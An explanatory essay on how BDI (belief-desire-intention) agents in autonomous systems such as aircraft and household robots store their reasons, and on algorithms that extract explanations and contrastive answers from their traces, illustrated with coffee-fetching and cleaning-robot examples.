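# How autonomous systems can justify their choices by their beliefs and goals

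## What is a rational agent, and where does it sit in an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that decides what to do and when to do it without direct human control. Common examples are driverless cars, unmanned aircraft, satellites and search-and-rescue robots. In some of these systems, a rational agent makes the high-level decisions. A rational agent is a program that explicitly stores its information, its aims and its ways of acting, and uses them to choose what to do. Because the reasons for a choice are readable in the program, the agent can report them afterwards, and engineers can examine them before the system goes into use.

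Suppose an unmanned aircraft near an aerodrome turns right, and an air traffic controller wants to know why. Under the British Rules of the Air, two aircraft approaching head-on with a danger of collision must each turn right, but an aircraft near an aerodrome must make its turns to the left unless told otherwise. The aircraft may therefore have detected oncoming traffic, received an instruction or had a software fault, and its radar track would look the same in each case. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) describe a decision-making agent for an unmanned aircraft that has to obey these rules. The agent stores beliefs about whether an object is approaching, whether the aircraft is near an aerodrome and whether it has had other instructions, so the controller's question has a definite answer, which depends on what the agent believed when it chose the turn.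 The three write that engineers care about what ordinary software does and when, and that when software makes its own decisions, they also need to ask why.

Some machines run without a person at the controls but do not make decisions in this sense. Dennis and Fisher's *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* distinguishes autonomous systems from automatic ones, which follow a fixed script, and from adaptive ones, which adjust rapidly and continuously to their surroundings. Its example is a legged robot walking in a straight line over tarmac, ice and sand. An adaptive controller shortens the robot's steps on the ice and lifts its legs higher on the sand, and the ground alone determines these adjustments. If the robot can also leave its line to examine an object of interest, it begins to count as autonomous, because the detour depends on its goals as well as on the ground. An onlooker may be unable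 to see this. Dennis and Fisher concede that the boundary is often hard to draw, particularly if the definition ignores how the system works inside.

Autonomy also comes in degrees. PACT, a scale common in aerospace, runs from tasks that a human carries out alone to a system that chooses and acts by itself. One level in between has two versions: the system acts once a person approves, or it acts unless a person objects. The system's reasons matter there too, since the person has to decide whether to agree. A driver would also want reasons from a car that refused to hand back control. Dennis and Fisher imagine a driver in a motorway convoy who asks for control just when the car's software has worked out that handing it over would very likely cause an accident.

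### The agent on top of the control system

According to Fisher and colleagues, many autonomous systems are built in layers. The bottom layer is hardware, which includes propulsion, sensors and actuators. Above it, a control layer handles all continuous tasks, such as following a flight path, and may use control equations, neural networks or genetic algorithms. The agent is on top and makes the few discrete choices. Once the agent of an unmanned aircraft has chosen a destination, the autopilot flies there on its own. The agent is needed again if the destination changes or something unexpected happens, such as a fault.

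The two upper layers do different work. A feedback controller repeatedly estimates the system's current state and sends out corrections. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) point out in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that small corrections will not help when a fuel line ruptures. Something has to detect that the line has failed and switch valves to bring another one into use.

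The control layer's numbers must be translated into statements the agent can reason with. A control system may store a vehicle's position as precise coordinates, while the agent needs only a belief about whether the vehicle is reasonably close to where it should be. Dennis and colleagues use a separate component, an abstraction engine, to turn sensor data into beliefs. The reasons the agent gives can be no more precise than these beliefs. For example, a satellite's agent can report that it believed the satellite was on its path, but not how close the satellite was to the edge of the permitted band, unless a programmer has provided a belief about that.

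Engineers traditionally put decisions and control into a single model, usually a hybrid automaton. A hybrid automaton is a set of states, each with its own equations for how the system moves, and conditions for jumping between them. Dennis and colleagues object that this tangles decision-making with control and scales badly as the decisions become more complex. They add that users often want a high-level account of why the system made a decision, and that such an account is difficult to extract from a hybrid automaton.

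The same problem is more severe in neural networks. A network can run a vehicle with no human help, yet the reasons for its actions are often opaque. Fisher and colleagues are willing to call such a network an agent, but they use the term "rational agent" for one that "has explicit reasons for making the choices it does" and can explain them if necessary. This sense of "rational" is weaker than the one used in economics. The definition doesn't require the agent's beliefs to be true or its choice to be the best one available.

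It is hard to establish how many working systems have this design. In Muehlhauser's interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher had only anecdotal information, mostly from conversations with academics and with aerospace and automotive engineers. He thought the design was spreading, often under other names, such as "executive" or "control module". He also wanted to keep the agent as small as possible. He thought high-level rules stay fairly transparent as their number grows, but the methods for proving things about them do not scale as well. So planning software sits in the lower modules, and the agent calls it and chooses among the plans it returns. The agent can then explain why it chose one route over another, but not why the planner offered those two routes.

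### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Most rational agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. A belief is a statement the agent holds about itself or its surroundings, and it may be incomplete or false. A desire, or goal, is something the agent is trying to bring about. An intention is a goal the agent has committed to, together with the plan it is carrying out to achieve it. These terms are names for data structures, and the programs work the same way whether or not a machine can believe or want anything in the human sense.

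The model began in philosophy, when Bratman (1987) asked what part plans play in human reasoning and developed a theory in which intentions are elements of partial plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains that, in Bratman's view, an intention involves a commitment to act. Someone can want something more than anything else without having that commitment. People tend to keep an intention without reconsidering it, and they reason about how to carry it out.

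*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this account of people into an outline for a machine. The world changes while an agent deliberates, possibly in ways that undermine the deliberation. Existing plans help by reducing what the agent has to consider. A person who has decided to read a certain book today only has to settle whether to get it from the library or the bookshop. In the proposed architecture, a filter removes options that conflict with the agent's current plans. An override mechanism lets a few of the conflicting options through for consideration anyway, because an agent that never reconsidered its plans would miss serious changes in its situation.

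Rao and Georgeff (1991) then gave Bratman's theory a logical form in which intention has equal status with belief and desire. Decision theorists doubted that a system needed all three, and *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) defended each with the example of air traffic management. The system needs stored beliefs because no single act of sensing shows it the whole situation; wind data, for instance, come only from some aircraft at some times and places. It needs desires because it has many objectives at once and may be unable to meet them all. Intentions were harder to defend, since classical decision theory would have the system choose again whenever circumstances changed. Rao and Georgeff replied that choosing takes time, during which circumstances may change again. A conventional program, on the other hand, runs to the end even when its course of action no longer makes sense. Storing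 the current intention lets the system keep to its plan and reconsider it only on certain occasions.

OASIS, an air traffic system tested at Sydney airport with live radar data, ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft. The agent that scheduled landings kept to its sequence until it believed all the aircraft had landed, or no longer believed the next one could make its assigned time. A change in the wind did not by itself make it recalculate. A controller who asked why the sequence stayed the same after the wind shifted would have needed to know about this commitment, because the agent's beliefs about the weather would not have explained why it kept the sequence.

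The software behind this work was PRS, the Procedural Reasoning System, which Georgeff and Lansky introduced in 1987, and its successor dMARS. Rao later distilled the approach into AgentSpeak, a simple logic-based language that Fisher and colleagues call the key ancestor of most of today's agent programming languages. Fisher and colleagues write their own agents in Gwendolen, which builds on Jason, a descendant of AgentSpeak. Researchers have programmed BDI agents for machines including a Mars rover, Earth-orbiting satellites and robot arms for processing nuclear waste, according to *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020).

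### From a plan to an action

Much of a BDI programmer's work is writing plans. A plan is a stored list of steps with a trigger (the event it responds to) and a context condition (what the agent must believe to be able to use the plan). Fisher and colleagues give a small example, a plan for getting something to eat.

| Part of the plan | In the program | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | `Goal(eat)` | The agent has the goal of eating |
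| Context condition | `Belief(has_money)` and `Belief(not has_food)` | It believes that it has money and that it has no food |
| Step 1 | `Goal(go_to_shop)` | Take on the goal of getting to the shop |
| Step 2 | `Action(buy_food)` | Have a subsystem buy food |
| Step 3 | `Goal(go_home)` | Take on the goal of getting home |
| Step 4 | `Action(eat)` | Eat |
| Step 5 | `+Belief(eaten)` | Store the belief that it has eaten |

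An interpreter, the program that runs the agent, applies such plans in a repeating cycle. The details differ between languages. In the version that the survey *BDI Agent Architectures* describes, the agent starts each cycle by collecting new events and updating its beliefs from what it perceives.

Suppose the agent believes that it has money, and a sensor reports an empty cupboard. The agent adds the belief that it has no food. From the waiting events, the interpreter selects a new goal, to eat, and looks for plans whose trigger matches this goal and whose context condition agrees with the agent's beliefs. The programmer has supplied two plans that match the goal, the shopping plan and a plan for eating what is already in the house. The second requires the agent to believe that it has food, so the agent's beliefs rule it out. If both plans had been open, the agent would have needed another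 way to choose between them, which agent languages provide. The agent now commits to the shopping plan. The interpreter places the plan's steps on a stack that belongs to the goal of eating, and the goal becomes an intention.

At the end of the cycle, the interpreter executes a step. Here the step is another goal, getting to the shop, so the agent does not move yet. The new goal becomes an event, and a later cycle has to find a plan for it. The interpreter moves on to the step of buying food only after the agent has reached the shop.

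If someone asks at this point why the agent bought food, the program contains several possible reasons. The agent had the goal of eating, believed that it had money but no food, and had completed the previous step of reaching the shop. A listener would probably care more about the lack of food than about the money, and selecting the useful reasons is a separate problem, but we don't have to guess the reasons from the agent's movements. The program contains no reason for the plan itself. The agent goes to a shop rather than a restaurant because the programmer wrote the plan that way, and the agent can't explain that choice any further.

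The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to Bratman's theory, that it does not show why a person acting for a reason must have a plan or an intention. In a Gwendolen program, the agent's actions always involve both, because it acts by executing steps from an intention's stack, and those steps come from a plan triggered by an event.

A context condition can also depend on what the agent does not believe. Dennis and colleagues print plans for a robot that searches a grid of squares for earthquake survivors. One plan lets the robot move on if it has no belief that a human is in its present square and believes that some other square is still unchecked. The plan also has the robot record the square it is leaving as empty. If its sensors have missed someone under the rubble, the robot therefore leaves for the same reason it would leave an empty square, and falsely believes that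 the square is empty.

The context condition has to hold when the agent adopts the plan, but the beliefs in it may not last. By the time the agent in the shopping example sits down to eat, it has food, so its current beliefs no longer include the reason for the trip. An agent that has to explain itself later needs a trace, a time-stamped record of its beliefs, chosen plans and actions during a run.

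A designer could get the same behaviour without storing beliefs, desires and intentions separately. Rao and Georgeff said this in 1995 but still recommended representing all three explicitly. They found this useful when a system has to communicate with people or other programs, and expected it to make the system easier to build, maintain and verify. Communication and verification have since become separate lines of work.

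To explain an action to people, a program searches the trace of one run for the beliefs and goals that led to it. Dennis and colleagues expect these explanations to help users become convinced over time that a system reasons competently. They also intend them for accident and near-miss reports, which should show what information the system had and what it was trying to do.

Verification happens before the system goes into service and has to cover runs that may never happen. Because the agent chooses among a limited number of plans based on beliefs it either has or lacks, an automatic search called model checking can work through every combination of information that might reach it. For the aircraft near the aerodrome, Fisher and colleagues used model checking to show that whenever the agent believes an object is approaching head-on, it also believes the aircraft's direction is to the right.

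## How does the agent work out why it did something?

The trace of a run holds far more than a listener wants to hear, especially if a robot has been running all day. The designers of an explainer, the program that searches the trace, have to decide what counts as a reason and then write rules to pick out the reasons.

### Beliefs, desires and valuings

Most designers have taken their list of reasons from psychology. Social psychologists often sorted explanations of behaviour into those that cite the person's character and those that cite the situation. Knobe and Malle point out that some ordinary explanations are hard to place in either group, such as that a man ran away because he thought there was a bear in the room. They write that people most commonly explain intentional behaviour by giving reasons, meaning the beliefs, desires and valuings behind the action. In Malle's account, a valuing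 is a positive or negative feeling about the action or its result, such as liking snow. In work on agents, the term has come to mean a preference for one available option over another.

*Grasping for Traits or Reasons?* asked participants to explain puzzling actions in their own words. In all four studies, they overwhelmingly offered mental states rather than character traits, even though no familiar script supplied a motive. The finding is useful for machines because people are most likely to ask about behaviour they did not expect.

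Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, add that people use the same concepts to explain what robots do. They conclude that a machine should explain itself in these terms because listeners already know them. This argument alone shows only that people would understand the explanations. People can talk about the beliefs and desires of almost any machine, including one that stores neither. The terms describe a BDI agent more accurately, because its beliefs and goals are stored items that the interpreter reads when it chooses a plan.

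Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, set out what else an explaining machine would need. They imagined a military robot that carries out a mission with little or no contact, then reports to a supervisor and answers questions. Some early expert systems could already replay the reasoning behind a single conclusion, but Langley and colleagues thought it far harder to account for a long series of decisions afterwards. They called this ability explainable agency. The robot must be able to explain the choices it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered and what it expected of each. It must also report what it did, in as much detail as the occasion requires, and explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted. It must do all of this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities familiar to people.

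Such a robot needs an episodic memory, a store of the states, actions and options it went through, and a way to retrieve the parts that answer a question. In 2017 Langley and colleagues knew of no system that had all these abilities. The trace of a BDI agent is a modest version of this memory. It contains little planning because the agent mostly chooses among plans that a programmer wrote.

Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, describe an explainer that Harbers and colleagues built for BDI agents. The agent keeps a log of its past mental states and actions, and an algorithm selects beliefs and goals from the log on request. The explanation for why a boy opened a window, for example, could be a belief (he thought someone was outside) or a goal (he wanted to see who it was). Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, notes that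 the method used particular fixed patterns to extract reasons and had no general algorithm. One pattern combines the goal with the beliefs that made the chosen action possible, as in "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room." This answer doesn't explain why the agent didn't get its coffee somewhere else.

### Reading reasons off a goal-plan tree

Winikoff and colleagues published a general algorithm in 2021. It works on a goal-plan tree, a diagram of the agent's program with the main goal at the top. Each goal branches into alternative ways to reach it, each with a condition that must hold before the agent can use it. Each alternative branches into steps, which are either goals with alternatives of their own or actions, which are at the bottom of the tree. An action may have a pre-condition, which must hold before the agent performs it, and a post-condition, which holds afterwards.

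The algorithm takes the tree, the trace of actions and a question of the form "why did you do X?". It returns a set of explanatory factors, each a desire, a belief or a valuing. If X is not in the trace, the answer is that the agent didn't do it. Otherwise the algorithm applies a few rules, which Winikoff restated in a slightly tidier form in 2026.

To find the desires, the program goes up the tree from the action to the top and collects the goals along the way. It skips any goal that is only a choice between options, because the option below it is more informative. For example, someone told that the agent wanted office coffee already knows that it wanted coffee.

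The program then looks for beliefs that made X possible. It collects the conditions on X and on everything above it in the tree. It also collects the pre-conditions of X and of the actions before it in the trace, since the agent could not have reached X without them. It leaves out any pre-condition that an earlier step in the same sequence was bound to bring about. For example, an agent must be at a shop to get coffee there, but if an earlier step took it to the shop, its location adds nothing to the explanation.

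So far the program has established how the agent was able to do X. To find out why the agent chose X, it goes back to each choice above the action and examines the options the agent did not take. If an option's condition was false, the agent could not have taken that option, and the program can add this to the explanation. Which failed conditions it adds depends on the type of choice. When the agent is free to take any open option, the program adds every failed condition. When the agent tries the options in a fixed order, the program adds only those of the options before the chosen one. When the options exclude one another, the program adds nothing, because the condition of the chosen option already implies that the others were false.

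The remaining options are those the agent could have taken but didn't. For each one, the program adds a valuing, which states that the agent preferred the option it took. The rule covers only free choices because, Winikoff reasons, the agent never has more than one option to compare in an ordered or exclusive choice.

### The trip for coffee

The standard example is an agent that gets coffee at a university. It has three ways of doing so.

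| Where | Quality and price | Condition | Steps, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Bad, free | A staff card is available | Get a staff card, go to the kitchen, get coffee |
| Ann's office | Good, free | Ann is in her office | Go to the office, take a pod, get coffee |
| Shop | Very good, expensive | The agent has money | Go to the shop, pay, get coffee |

Getting a staff card is itself a goal, which the agent can achieve by fetching its own card or a colleague's. In Winikoff's run, the agent fetched its own card, went to the kitchen and got coffee there. A colleague's card was also available, the agent had money, and Ann was out. Someone now asks why the agent fetched its own card.

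The program moves up from this action through the goals of getting a staff card, getting kitchen coffee and getting coffee. The first and last of these only offer a choice, so kitchen coffee is the only desire in the answer. The agent's ownership of a card is both the pre-condition of fetching it and the condition of that option, but the answer is a set, so it lists this once. The kitchen option has its own condition, that a staff card is available. Of the options the agent did not take, Ann's office was unavailable, while the shop and the colleague's card were available. The answer therefore contains six factors.

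| Factor | In words | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| `D: getKitchenCoffee` | The agent wanted to get coffee from the kitchen | Goal above the action |
| `B: ownCard` | It believed it had its own card | Pre-condition of the action and condition of the option |
| `B: staffCardAvailable` | It believed a staff card was available | Condition of the kitchen option |
| `B: ¬AnnInOffice` | It believed Ann was not in her office | Failed condition of the office option |
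| `V: getShopCoffee < getKitchenCoffee` | It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Open option not taken |
| `V: getOthersCard < getOwnCard` | It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Open option not taken |

Few people would want to hear all six factors. A listener who only wondered about the agent's choice of card needs just two, and Ann's whereabouts have little to do with that choice. Later work therefore lets the questioner name the alternative they had expected.

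The rules give a slightly shorter explanation for the next action, going to the kitchen. The choice between cards is not above this action in the tree, so the explanation omits the preference for the agent's own card and keeps the other five factors. The last action, getting the coffee, is quite different but has the same five-factor explanation. Its pre-conditions, having a card and being in the kitchen, add no factors because earlier steps were bound to satisfy them.

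The 2021 version added a factor that separates them. If a later action needs the result of an earlier one and can only come after it, the program reports that the agent did the first so that it could do the second. For example, the agent went to the kitchen because it had to be there to get coffee. Winikoff and colleagues also dealt with failure. Suppose the agent sets out for Ann's office to get pod coffee, but Ann has left for a meeting by the time it arrives, so it goes to the shop instead. Asked why it went to the shop, the agent answers that it has money, that it prefers good coffee to bad, and that it tried to get pod coffee and failed. This partly provides the account of changed plans that Langley and colleagues asked for.

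A second algorithm turns the factors into English. For this step, the programmer annotates each way of getting coffee with its quality, cost and distance, and ranks these attributes by importance. If quality ranks highest and the agent went to the shop, it can explain that the shop has the best coffee. If it chose the kitchen despite this ranking, it can explain that the kitchen was cheaper and closer.

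### When the same action happens twice

The algorithm assumes that an action has one place in the tree and that each condition was either true or false when the agent reached it. But many robots repeat the same actions. The Jason agent language comes with an example of a cleaning robot that goes from one location to the next looking for garbage. In an adapted version, the robot's goal is to check these locations, or slots. If it finds no garbage in its current slot, its plan is to move to the next one and then take on the goal of checking slots again.

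This plan contains its own goal, so a tree of it would never end. The robot also makes the same move many times, so "why did you move to the next slot?" could refer to any of those moves. On some occasions the robot believed that there was no garbage, and on others it believed that there was. A tree with a single truth value for the condition cannot represent both.

Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, in *AgentSpeaX*, solve the problem by adding times, which are positions in the order of events rather than clock readings. The question is then why the agent did X at time t, and every factor in the answer also has a time. For each time, the trace records the agent's beliefs, the plans it has adopted (with the details of the occasion filled in) and the step it carried out.

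The rules resemble the earlier ones, but the program applies them to the plans the agent adopted during the run. To explain X by the agent's desires, the program finds each plan in which the agent performed X, directly or through a subgoal, and reports that plan's goal and when the agent adopted the plan. It dates a belief in a context condition to when the agent chose the plan, not when it acted. A time-stamped explanation can therefore still show that the shopping agent believed it had no food when it set out.

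The explainer is a separate program. The agent reports each step to it during the run, and this does not change how the agent reasons. Winikoff and colleagues also define two messages, AskWhy and TellWhy, that let one agent ask another for its reasons. The asking agent suspends the intention it was working on until the reply arrives.

### The cleaning robot's answer

Winikoff and colleagues demonstrated the explainer on a run in which the robot moved to the next slot at time 1, picked up garbage at time 2, then moved towards another position and dropped the garbage at time 4. They asked the explainer why the robot picked up garbage at time 2, and its answer was eight lines long.

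| Output | Time | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Context condition `not(garbage(r1))` | 1 | The robot chose a plan because it believed there was no garbage where it was |
| Desire `checkslot_rec` | 1 | It was carrying out the plan to move on and check again |
| Context condition `garbage(r1)` | 2 | It chose a plan because it believed there was garbage where it was |
| Failed condition `not(garbage(r1))` | 2 | It could not use the plan to move on |
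| Desire `checkslot_base` | 2 | It was carrying out the other plan for checking slots |
| Desires `carry_to`, `take` and `ensure_pick_rec` (three lines) | 2 | It was carrying the garbage away, which involved taking it and making sure it had picked it up |

The answer is easy to follow in chronological order. At time 1 the robot found no garbage, so it moved on and renewed its goal of checking slots. At time 2 it found some, so the condition for moving on was now false. The robot took the other plan, which led through several subgoals to picking up the garbage. Without the times, the robot would seem to have acted both because there was garbage and because there was none.

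The output still needs work before an ordinary user could read it. Some desires appear under plan labels, `checkslot_rec` and `checkslot_base`, although both plans serve the same goal. Two of the lines for time 2 also amount to the same fact, that there was garbage. Elsewhere in the paper, Winikoff and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that gives a friendlier answer, which includes a preference for taking the garbage to the bin over exploring further. The real output contains no preference. Jason goes through the plans for a goal in the order the programmer wrote them and takes the first one whose condition holds. At time 2 the condition for moving on did not hold, so the robot did not have that plan as an alternative.

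The method relies on several assumptions. Each step may appear in only one plan, so programmers have to rename a step if it appears in others. The explainer uses only pre-conditions and post-conditions that someone has written down, and standard AgentSpeak programs often lack them. It can follow a simple rule, such as that a room with visible debris is dirty, but not a rule that refers to itself or has several possible derivations. Winikoff and colleagues argue that these restrictions may cause explanations to omit details or include unnecessary factors, but never to be false.

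The method doesn't yet fully handle plans that an agent adopts because one of its beliefs has changed. Robots often have to react to events this way, so I think this gap is more serious than the restrictions on rules.

For the demonstration, the researchers translated the Jason run by hand into the format that the explainer reads. They had software that records a trace automatically, but had not yet written the filter to extract the relevant parts. The demonstration therefore tests the rules on a record that people prepared, but a complete system would have to produce that record itself.

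### One run at three levels

A label like `checkslot_rec` may help a programmer, but it is useless to the robot's owner. In *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025) propose explaining the same run in three ways, for developers, designers and end users. In their example, a household robot brings its owner beer from the fridge but refuses a request that would exceed the daily limit set by the Department of Health.

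The end user learns that the robot refused because it could not satisfy the request under the daily limit. The designer learns, in BDI terms, that the goal that the owner has a beer has failed and that an intention is handling the failure with a plan called `too_much_beer`. The developer gets a log with numbered reasoning cycles, the source code of the plan and an entry for each internal operation.

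Each level has its own events and its own explanation function, which determines which of those events explain which others. A mapping connects every event at the upper levels to at least one event on the level below. Explanations must also agree between levels, so if one event explains another at the design level, the log entries mapped to the first must be part of the explanation of the log entries mapped to the second. An account for designers can therefore leave out detail, but it can't include a cause that is missing from the log.

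However, the designers of the explainer have to define what counts as a cause, because the log doesn't determine it. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in a short summary under the same title, describe the definitions in their prototype. At the developer's level, the explanation of an event is the closest goal that belongs to the same intention. At the design level, the explanation is the closest event that caused the one being explained, so a new intention explains an action, and a new goal explains the intention. The prototype covers only these two levels. To give end users explanations, someone would first have to write down the events that matter in the household, for example from a description of how the robot should serve beer. The framework also deals with only one agent at a time. Yan, Nardin and colleagues have since turned to systems of several agents in *Exploiting the MAOP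 Approach for Multi Level Explainability*.

The example shows why the levels need different words as well as different amounts of detail. The last line of the sample log for developers records that the robot dropped the goal of the owner having a beer because it had achieved it, even though the owner has no beer. Presumably the interpreter counts a goal as achieved once the plan for handling its failure has finished. A Jason programmer would understand this, but an owner would take the log entry for a lie.

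### Is the explanation faithful?

A faithful explanation names what actually produced the choice. There is a good argument that explanations from a BDI trace do this, because the trace records the same event and beliefs that the interpreter used to choose the plan. If the cleaning robot had not believed that there was garbage at time 2, its program would have sent it to the next slot. Winikoff and colleagues warn that the link between the recorded beliefs and the choice may weaken if a language model generates the plans, because such plans lack a stable symbolic structure.

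The argument requires a complete and correct trace and concerns only what the agent believed. The search-and-rescue robot that missed a survivor under the rubble would faithfully report that it had no belief that a human was there. A faithful explanation can help an investigator find this error, but it doesn't show that the robot was right to leave.

Explanations also have to end somewhere. In the framework of Yan and colleagues, a user can keep asking for the cause of a cause until the chain reaches an event that may have no further explanation, such as a sensor reading or a goal that the developer gave the agent at the start. The chain does not include the reasons for the design. For example, the beer robot tells its owner that the Department of Health does not allow any more beer, but the department appears in the program only in the text of that message. The robot believes that the limit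 is ten, but has no belief about who set it or why.

A trace can show when a belief changed. Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* uses another version of the beer robot, which finds the fridge empty and orders more beer. Their program goes back through the trace to the last event that affected the relevant belief and finds when the robot stopped believing that there was beer in the fridge. The program can't go back further than the log. If a camera missed a bottle at the back of the fridge, the program couldn't find that mistake, because it happened before the agent received any belief about the bottle.

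People can also compare their own view of events with the agent's. In *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021), two participants, normally a human and the agent, reveal their versions of what happened to each other step by step until they find a difference or conclude that they agree. For example, an owner who believes there is beer in the fridge could discover that the robot believes there is none, though someone would have to check the fridge to find out who is right.

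Beliefs that the agent derives from rules are harder to trace. Davies and Esfandiari concede that their program can miss them, because the log may contain no event for a change in a derived belief. Yan and colleagues' code for the beer robot shows why this can matter. The robot refuses to hand over a beer if it believes the owner has had too much, and it derives this belief by checking whether the day's count is greater than ten. After ten beers the count is not greater than ten, so the robot hands over an eleventh. It refuses the twelfth, explaining that it may not give more than ten a day. An explanation that cites the belief "too much beer" is faithful, but it doesn't mention the rule behind the belief, which contains the programming error.

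Preferences are the weakest part of the guarantee. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues write in *No Pizza for You* that programmers often settle the choice between plans by the order of the plans in a file, or by criteria that stay implicit. When an agent does not take an open option, the algorithm for goal-plan trees infers a valuing, meaning that the agent preferred the option it took. If the tree treated a choice as free but the interpreter just took the first open plan in the file, the explanation would report a preference that had no part in the decision.

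Even when the agent has preferences, the bare factor gives little information about them. In the 2021 version of the coffee story, the person who wants coffee cares most about quality and would use the shop if he had money. In Winikoff's later run, the agent has money but goes to the kitchen, and the answer includes its preference for kitchen coffee. A listener can't tell from the six factors whether the agent was saving money, avoiding a walk or following the order of a list.

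AgentSpeaX has a stricter rule for Jason programs and adds a valuing only if the trace contains separate information about preferences. This avoids inventing preferences, but if two plans are available and Jason takes the first one, the explanation has no factor to show that their order determined the choice. Davies and Esfandiari recommend that agent platforms record whether they selected a plan by order, priority or another tie-breaking method.

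A designer can also make the agent compute its preferences. Cranefield and colleagues describe a care robot that chooses a meal for its user by weighing values such as health, wealth and sustainability. Each value v has a target level T(v) and a current level S(v), which falls over time if nothing is done for it. The importance of the value for a goal g is

importance(v) = salience(v, g) × f(T(v) − S(v)),

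where the salience is how much the value matters for that goal, and f is a function that the designer chooses. The programmer annotates the plans with their effects. Eating the frozen meal adds 10 to health, for instance, while eating toast takes 10 away. A solver then selects the plans with the best weighted result. If the user's health level has dropped far below its target, the robot may choose the frozen meal over the pizza the user would like most. A valuing based on these numbers would be as faithful as a belief from a context condition, because the robot used the numbers to make the choice.

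## How does the agent answer "why this and not that?"

People who ask an agent why it did something often have an alternative in mind. For example, someone who asks why the agent fetched its own staff card may have expected it to borrow a colleague's. Researchers call this alternative the foil. A contrastive explanation explains only the difference between the action and the foil, so the same action needs different explanations for different foils.

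*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) retells a story that Garfinkel used to make this point. A journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist probably wanted to know why he was a robber at all.

Miller builds on a rule by the philosopher Lipton, the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. Suppose a program classifies a picture as a crow. The beak, feathers and wings are good reasons for this label, but they don't help someone who asks why the bird isn't a magpie, because magpies have them too. A useful answer would mention the magpie's white colouring. The foil, here the magpie, also shows how much the questioner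 already knows, since anyone who suggests a magpie has seen that the picture shows a bird.

### Do people name the alternative?

According to Miller's survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), most authors hold that every why-question has a foil, even if nobody states it, and that listeners are good at inferring it. Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. They think people sometimes ask why out of curiosity, to learn how a fact fits into the world, and then want the whole chain of causes. In their view, contrastive questions typically come from surprise.

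Studies of actual questions only partly support the majority view that why-questions are contrastive. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans that planning software had produced in three scenarios and collected 168 questions. They classified 151 of these (89.9%) as contrastive. However, 75 of the 151 had the form "why is this action in the plan, rather than not being in it?" Almost any why-question about an action fits that description, so the high figure doesn't show that most participants had a particular alternative in mind. Only 35 questions were about why the plan used one action rather than another in a given situation.

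Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, asked 100 people what they would want to ask household robots they had seen in videos or read about. Of the 1,893 questions, just under 10% were why-questions, and 28% of those named an alternative, or foil. One participant, for instance, asked why a robot had thrown away the milk immediately instead of asking first. An explainer that accepts only questions with a named foil could handle about 50 of the 1,893. To answer most of the other why-questions, an explainer would have to work out the foil itself.

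The same participants also asked 77 what-if questions, such as what happens if the robot drops a piece of clothing. Winikoff distinguishes such hypothetical questions, which are about something that did not happen, from contrastive questions, which are about something the agent did and mention an alternative only for comparison. A program can use the trace and the agent's plans to explain why the agent fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, but to find out what the agent would have done without any card, it would have to work through the plans with beliefs the agent never had. Winikoff leaves hypothetical questions to future work, although participants in the study by Wachowiak and colleagues rated questions about possible problems as the most important for a robot to answer and gave why-questions the second-lowest average rating.

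For planning software, Krarup and colleagues answer a contrastive question by adding the foil (the alternative the user asked about) to the planning problem as a constraint and solving the problem again. The user can then compare the new plan with the original and add further constraints. A BDI agent usually doesn't need to construct the alternative, because a programmer has already written it as a plan with a context condition.

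A contrastive question can also compare two events that both happened, such as why a robot skipped the dining room today but cleaned it yesterday. Miller treats this as a separate type of question because the explanation has to compare two situations, rather than one situation and an imagined outcome. The methods for BDI agents described below all deal with a single run.

### The foil as a filter

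Winikoff's 2026 method starts from the full explanation that the goal-plan tree gives for an action and uses the foil to filter it. The program finds the lowest point in the tree above both the action and the foil, where the agent made the choice that led to one and not the other. Goals and conditions higher up apply to both, so the program drops them. It keeps the goals and conditions between this point and the action, along with the failed conditions and preferences that belong to the choice.

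The program drops all pre-conditions from the full explanation except those of the action itself. Winikoff argues that asking about an action implies that it was the first one the person did not expect, so the actions before it need no explanation.

In the coffee example, the full explanation for why the agent fetched its own card has six factors. If the questioner expected the agent to fetch a colleague's card, only two of those factors remain.

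| Factor in the full explanation | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted kitchen coffee | Dropped | Either card would have served this goal |
| It believed it had its own card | Kept | Only fetching its own card required this |
| It believed a staff card was available | Dropped | This is a condition for kitchen coffee, whichever card the agent uses |
| It believed Ann was not in her office | Dropped | This concerns the earlier choice of where to get coffee |
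| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Dropped | This concerns the same earlier choice |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Kept | This concerns the choice between the cards |

The agent can now answer that it had its own card and preferred to use it. A colleague's card was also available, so only the preference decided the choice. The short answer therefore depends on a valuing, the kind of factor most likely to misrepresent how the agent chose.

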